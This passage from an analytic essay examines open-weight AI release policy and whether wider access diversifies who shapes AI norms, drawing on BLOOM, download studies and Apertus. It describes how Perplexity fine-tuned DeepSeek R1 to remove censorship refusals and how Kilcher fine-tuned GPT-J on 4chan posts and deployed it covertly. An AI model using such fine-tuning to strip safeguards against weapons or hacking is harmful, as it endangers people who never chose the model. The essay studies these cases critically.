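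A threshold based on training computation avoids most of this. The 32-billion-weight university model above would be exempt under the EU's threshold, and so would nearly all academic fine-tuning. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small team could train a capable open model further for hacking with a fraction of the original computation, and a law based only on computation would not cover the result. Legislators could deal with this by also covering models deliberately trained for hacking or biology, whatever their size, and by letting a public body such as AISI or CAISI test universities' models for free.

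A review would also delay release. A 30-day review, like the one in the American scheme, would last about a third of the 93 days by which the best closed models lead open ones. A university could miss a conference deadline as a result, but that seems a minor drawback in the rare case where the model might be dangerous.

A compulsory system also needs limits on the officials who run it. Without a new law, the US government would have to base such a system on an existing power, and Just Security expects the courts to block any attempt without a plausible basis in statute. Congress would also have to allow for a free-speech challenge, since US courts have treated some computer code as speech and haven't settled whether weights qualify. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.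 The Center for American Progress says the government should have to disclose any restriction, including one on open weights, and defend it in court. Those protections would matter even more to a university than to Anthropic, which had lawyers and press attention when its models went offline.

The objection that a national rule can't stop foreign developers is harder to answer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that China might see a proposal for joint standards as an attack on its industry if the United States had no leading open models of its own. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who publish models that meet performance and safety standards. A payment can't stop a developer that doesn't want the money, but it could get open-weight models tested without a ban. Universities could also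 compete if the government set a smaller prize for smaller models.

The EU requires more testing than the United States does, and its rules apply to any company that offers a model there, including Chinese companies. For models above the threshold, a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, which gives the Commission someone to contact. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, and it would have difficulty collecting one from a company with no European business.

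## Does wider access diversify who shapes the ethical norms of AI?

A review board brings outsiders into release decisions by asking for their advice. In the paper that introduced OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues at Meta wrote that they hoped sharing the model would also "increase the diversity of voices defining the ethical considerations of such technologies". They argued that the research community as a whole should define risk, harm, bias and toxicity, and that this is "only possible when models are available for study".

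Later that month, Liang and colleagues made the related argument that researchers from different cultures, languages and disciplines needed to examine a model, because no single organisation had a wide enough range of perspectives to foresee its long-term problems. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab went further, arguing that every model reflects the assumptions of the people who trained it and that open weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. The company also thinks that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it.

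Liang and colleagues mainly wanted outsiders to find problems, while Thinking Machines wants them to change the model. Zhang and colleagues' hope is the most ambitious, because it would have outsiders help define the ethics of the technology as well as comment on it.

Releasing models to outside researchers can diversify who shapes the ethical norms of AI only if more people get access, a more varied group uses it, and their work changes how models behave or what developers and lawmakers accept. Outsiders can have at least four kinds of influence, each with different requirements.

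| Kind of influence | Example | What an outsider needs | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing harms | Measuring how a model treats disabled job candidates | An API or the weights, depending on the harm | Nobody, to publish the result; the developer, to fix the model |
| Changing a model's values by fine-tuning | Removing political censorship from a copy | Usually the weights, plus examples and computing power | Nobody, for one's own copy |
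| Setting rules for release | Writing a licence that others adopt | Time, expertise and a reputation | Developers or legislators |
| Setting the defaults of the most used models | Deciding what a popular chatbot refuses to discuss | A part in the company's decision | The developer |

### Who makes and uses open models?

Access has widened since 2022, when Meta vetted every applicant for OPT-175B. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) found that licences requiring approval discriminate against some regions and organisations. By 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than two million public models (Hugging Face, 2026), most of which people can download without applying for access.

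It is harder to establish whether a more varied group uses the models. Two large studies count downloads, but they group them by the developer's country rather than the downloader's, so when a laboratory in Lagos downloads Alibaba's Qwen, it adds to China's total.

The broader of the two studies, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), examined 851,000 models of all kinds and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the last year of the study, all American developers together had 15.8% of downloads and Chinese developers had 17.1%. Individuals with no known affiliation had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%.

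That apparently wide spread of influence partly reflects people repackaging other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. The most downloaded group, lmstudio-community, mainly does this. Compressing a model makes it available to more people, but the person who compresses it usually isn't trying to change how it behaves.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) looked only at about 1,500 prominent language models and found much more concentration. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen alone had 942 million. The study puts every developer in one of these three regions, so it can't show whether developers in Africa or Latin America are gaining influence. Downloads are also a rough guide to use, because an automated program may fetch the same model every day, while a company may download it once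 and serve millions of customers.

Fine-tuned models give a better idea of whose choices spread. In February 2026, 69% of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand counted started from Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024, and 11% started from Meta's Llama. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with an index that economists use, the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if one developer has the whole market and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. Applied to these adaptations, Qwen and Llama alone give:

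concentration ≥ 0.69² + 0.11² ≈ 0.49

By late November 2026 people had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Many people are therefore adapting models, but most of them start from one company's choices. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen to summarise Korean court rulings will probably leave its treatment of politics or religion unchanged.

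Open weights let developers choose which foreign models to build on, and developers in South Korea have switched quickly. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on a study by a South Korean think tank. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on South Korean ones. In 2023 the American share was 79.5%. Such quick switching puts at least some pressure on the companies that make the original models.

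Most published adaptations also reach hardly anyone. By July 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 total downloads, and 1.5% of model pages accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report.

### Does openness leave power where it was?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that open models alone wouldn't spread power. They accepted that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model. But a few companies still control most of the computing power needed to train a large one, and can pay for the data and the many workers who label and check it. Developers also mostly build models with free software that came from Meta and Google. If outsiders improve a company's open model, the company can easily use their improvements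 in its products.

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes a similar point in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). He writes that an open licence doesn't make a system accessible to those who need it most if the data, computing power and expertise are elsewhere. He also notes that no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the standard that an international alliance uses to certify software and data as digital public goods.

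One reply is that much useful work doesn't need a large model. About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's study were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which fit on a single specialised processor. Another is that governments can provide the computing power. BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer, and the Apertus models on a Swiss one.

These replies work fairly well for studying or adapting a model, but less well for building one that competes with the leading models, which costs far more than most public projects can afford. The objection is therefore strongest when it concerns setting the defaults of the most used models, and weakest when it concerns exposing harms.

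### Who shaped BLOOM?

The BigScience project tried to involve a varied group before training rather than after release. It grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French bodies that run the Jean Zay supercomputer. The organisers first sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations to fill gaps in regions and fields, then opened the project to everyone. They approached grassroots groups, national libraries and universities while the goals could still change.

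More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace direct contributions to the results from 365 of them. They found locations for 308 contributors, who lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. The African countries they name are Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. Linåker and colleagues cite 66 countries, which may include people who took part without leaving a traceable contribution.

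The project was less varied by profession. In a survey at the end, most respondents were computer scientists who worked mainly with other computer scientists, and some disliked the dominance of English. Only 24 participants answered, so these results are weak evidence. Most participants were volunteers, and the project had no legal entity that could pay them, which favoured people with spare time or an employer who let them join.

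Even so, participants influenced parts of the model that outsiders normally can't. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out that developers trained most large models mainly on English text. BigScience chose 46 natural languages for BLOOM and held events at which participants catalogued sources in languages they knew. OPT-175B's training text was mostly English, so a researcher in Nairobi who got its weights could test its Swahili but do little about the lack of Swahili in its training.

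Participants also wrote an ethical charter. The drafters expected people from different cultures to rank values differently, so they didn't require everyone to agree on an order. They based this on value pluralism, the view that several values can matter without one outranking the rest, and on the Confucian idea of harmony. They alternated live meetings, where discussions could become emotional, with written comments. Getting people to take part was hard, but it became easier once they had a first draft to react to.

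The participants adopted the final version of the charter through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that this left less room to discuss individual points, but it reached people who had no time for the debates. Working groups then applied the charter's values to their own decisions, including which data to use and how to license BLOOM.

Hugging Face's chief science officer had final authority over the project's decisions. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full-time, and only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Volunteers could argue for a different charter or data policy, but they couldn't have trained the model without Hugging Face.

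A member of EleutherAI who spoke to Linåker and colleagues made almost the opposite complaint, that BigScience made decisions by committee, which took a lot of time and produced compromises rather than agreement. Both criticisms may be right, because a project can consult very widely on its principles and still need a small group to meet a training deadline.

### When do outsiders get to take part?

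Linåker and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 14 open language-model projects, including BLOOM, Llama and OLMo. They interviewed 17 developers from companies, research institutes and volunteer groups in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. In most projects, the developer chose a few partners before release, and a much larger group joined afterwards. By then the developer had usually chosen the training data and made the main decisions about how the model should behave.

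The researchers sorted the projects into five forms of governance: a company running the project alone, as Meta did with Llama; a research institute leading it; several institutes sharing it under a grant agreement; a grassroots project backed by a non-profit; and a grassroots project backed by a company. Grassroots projects invited the most people to take part, but a core team usually made the important decisions.

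Poland's SpeakLeash Foundation is typical. Its online community has about 3,500 passive members and 100 active ones, and members gave more than 60,000 answers to a survey on what counts as toxic text. Zhang and colleagues wanted a wider community to define toxicity, and the survey comes close to that. But the founders make the critical decisions about training the foundation's Bielik models, partly because few people in Poland have the expertise.

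The Aya project, run by the non-profit arm of the Canadian company Cohere, recruited more than 3,000 contributors to cover 101 languages. An organiser said speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help because they knew how it felt to be left out of language models. Members of Masakhane, which works on African languages, said outsiders had previously collected African data that African researchers then had to pay to use.

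People who contribute to a project without a say in its decisions can end up providing free labour for those who make them. The best reply is that open projects let contributors leave and take the work with them. Some BigScience groups became separate projects, and contributors later took its code and methods to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. A volunteer who disagrees with how SpeakLeash trains Bielik can publish another version. This gives contributors more influence than a company's feedback form would, though they still have to find the computing power and persuade others to use their version.

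The most participatory projects also weren't the most popular. Linåker and colleagues began with 250 widely downloaded models, noticed that community-driven projects were missing, and added some by hand. They interviewed only developers, so the interviews provide evidence about how developers work but not about how the projects affected people outside them.

### Exposing harms

Facial analysis provides the clearest evidence that a different kind of researcher can change AI. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, became interested in the subject after face-detection software failed to recognise her face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

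Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then checked what the companies had done about it. All three had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of these women. That contrast suggests that public criticism, more than general technical progress, prompted the improvement, though two audits aren't enough to rule out other causes.

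The researchers needed no access to model weights to do this, only the ability to submit photographs and see the answers. Weights matter for harms that outputs alone can't explain. Wang and colleagues, for example, needed them to show that fine-tuning had increased the penalty for disabled job candidates.

Access to OPT-175B seems to have produced less of this work than Meta hoped, since only one of the eleven kinds of project in its July 2022 summary mentioned bias. The case is much stronger across open models in general, where researchers in universities and small groups have found harms that developers had missed or hadn't disclosed. These researchers can publish without anyone's agreement, but the developer still decides whether to act. The companies in the facial-analysis audit had an added incentive to act because it named them.

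### Changing a model's values by fine-tuning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, it often refused to answer or repeated the official position. The American search company Perplexity retrained the model to change this and published the new version on 18 February as R1 1776, named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence.

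Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored topics. It used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions on those topics, and ran it on its users' questions to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then paired the prompts with factual answers and trained R1 on them. The company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that it now answered them and reasoned roughly as well as before.

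The change was real but not perfectly stable. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The uncompressed version resisted their attempts to bring back censored answers, but compressing it restored some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. People with modest hardware often run compressed copies, so they might get a model with some of its old norms restored.

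R1 1776, Perplexity's modified version of DeepSeek's R1, shows that an outsider can change a model's norms without the developer's agreement. It is weaker evidence that access diversifies who sets those norms, because Perplexity was a well-funded American company that used its own view of which answers were factual. The change also applied only to Perplexity's version, and DeepSeek's chatbot continued to use DeepSeek's own.

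Apertus shows how a developer can make this kind of revision easier. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The team believes developers of an open model should disclose its values, along with its weights, data, code and training recipes. It published a charter of principles meant to guide the models' behaviour and based the smaller model's final stage of training on it. The team also released the checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can measure what the charter training changed, or train an earlier checkpoint on a different charter.

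Apertus's published charter is a much better starting point for disagreement than a model whose values people have to guess from its answers. The first version of Apertus was also trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and the team names pluralism as a founding goal. But being able to read the charter doesn't give people a vote on it. The institutions listed on the report's opening page are all Swiss, and the team follows Swiss and European ethical and legal standards. A Kenyan cooperative that prefers other principles can make its own version of the model if it has the expertise and the computers.

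### Removing norms that other people value

The method that removed censorship from R1 can remove any other restraint a model has learned. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. He then used bots to post more than 30,000 of the model's messages there without telling the forum's users. Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model. Percy Liang and Rob Reich, who had proposed the review board with two colleagues a month earlier, organised a public letter condemning the deployment, and more than 300 people signed it.

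Kilcher and Perplexity each took an open model, trained it on examples they had chosen, and released a version its original developer hadn't intended. Most people will approve of one change more than the other because of their views on racism and censorship, and access to the weights doesn't help anyone decide which norms to keep.

Supporters of openness can answer that a closed developer also imposes its norms on people who reject them, and that a single company's mistakes reach every user. They can add that the law already forbids many of the worst uses of an altered model. These arguments are good when the disagreement is about politics, religion or taste, but weaker when it is about safeguards against weapons and hacking, because many of the people an altered model puts at risk never chose to use it.

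The response to Kilcher also shows that a research community can express a shared norm after the fact. The signatories had no power over the model, but Hugging Face did because it hosted the files.

### Setting rules for release

Building open models has led governments to listen to some outsiders. Biderman put EleutherAI's case to the US Senate, for example. In July 2023 EleutherAI joined Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and two other organisations in asking EU legislators to regulate open-source developers more lightly in the AI Act. The final Act exempts these developers from some duties. The six organisations probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because the French government and the company Mistral also pushed for lighter rules.

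The effect of BLOOM's licence is easier to trace. Stable Diffusion's developers adapted its terms for their own model, and thousands of people who built on Stable Diffusion then kept the restrictions. A set of forbidden uses that volunteers had discussed in 2022 therefore reached far more people than BLOOM did. But developers adopted these restrictions by choice, and several leading ones have since moved to licences without such restrictions.

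Organisations with staff, lawyers and a reputation had most of this influence. A student who downloads a model doesn't gain a say in legislation. Large companies can also use the language of openness to much greater effect, as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta did in their July 2026 letter. There is moderate evidence that open releases have brought new organisations into arguments about rules, but little that they have brought in the wider public.

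### Setting the defaults of popular models

Most people use chatbots without fine-tuning them, so the developer decides what a chatbot refuses, how it discusses politics and whose customs it treats as normal. Outsiders have occasionally changed these defaults, but mostly in ways that didn't involve public weights.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and found that it showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on the company's own principles. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules used in training.

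The participants therefore had a small but direct effect on a widely used model without needing its weights. But Anthropic chose the method, invited only Americans, and decided which of the participants' principles to adopt. In 2026, researchers using Fable 5 as a closed service also got Anthropic to change course by complaining about the model's hidden limits.

Public weights can influence developers indirectly. A finding from an open model may embarrass the developer of a closed model into checking its own, and a company may adopt a popular adaptation of its model. Open models also let countries and businesses choose their own defaults, as the developers of Thai and Polish models have done. There is still little evidence that wider access has changed the defaults of the leading closed chatbots.

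### Access and collective decisions

People who say that open weights democratise AI may mean several things. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues separated four of them in *Democratising AI* (2023).

| What becomes more democratic | What it means | What publishing weights contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A good deal, for people who have the hardware or can pay a host |
| Development | More people can help design and build it | A good deal, though most start from a few companies' models |
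| Profits | More people share in the money it makes | Some, since others can build businesses on the model, but the developer keeps its own income |
| Governance | More people influence decisions about AI | Knowledge, and control over one's own copy, but no vote on rules that bind everyone |

Giving more people access to a model can conflict with making its governance more democratic. If a representative group of citizens concluded that a dangerous model should stay closed, following their decision would make governance more democratic but limit who could use the model. Seger and colleagues therefore argue that a developer can't justify a release just by calling it democratic. The developer also has to consider how people affected by the decision might take part in making it.

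Liang and colleagues similarly argued at the end of their 2022 proposal that making AI available to everyone does not by itself make it democratic. They valued openness, but thought democracy also needs fair procedures through which people govern together, and they wanted the review board to provide one.

If people disagree about whether a model should discuss assisted dying, public weights let each group train its own copy without having to persuade the others. A Dutch clinic can train its copy to explain the law and the options, while a Catholic hospital trains its own to refer patients to a chaplain. This is an advantage of access over a vote, which would leave one of them with a model it thought was wrong.

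Now suppose the clinic and the hospital disagree about whether a model should help design a virus. They need a common rule, because one permissive copy could endanger everyone. Publishing the weights would settle the question in favour of whoever wanted the fewest limits.

Access can still improve such a decision, because researchers who have studied the model can tell the decision-makers what it can do and whom it harms, but the decision-makers don't have to listen. Researchers given access to Meta's OPT-175B could publish their views on harm, bias and toxicity, but Meta alone decided whether those views would affect its next release.
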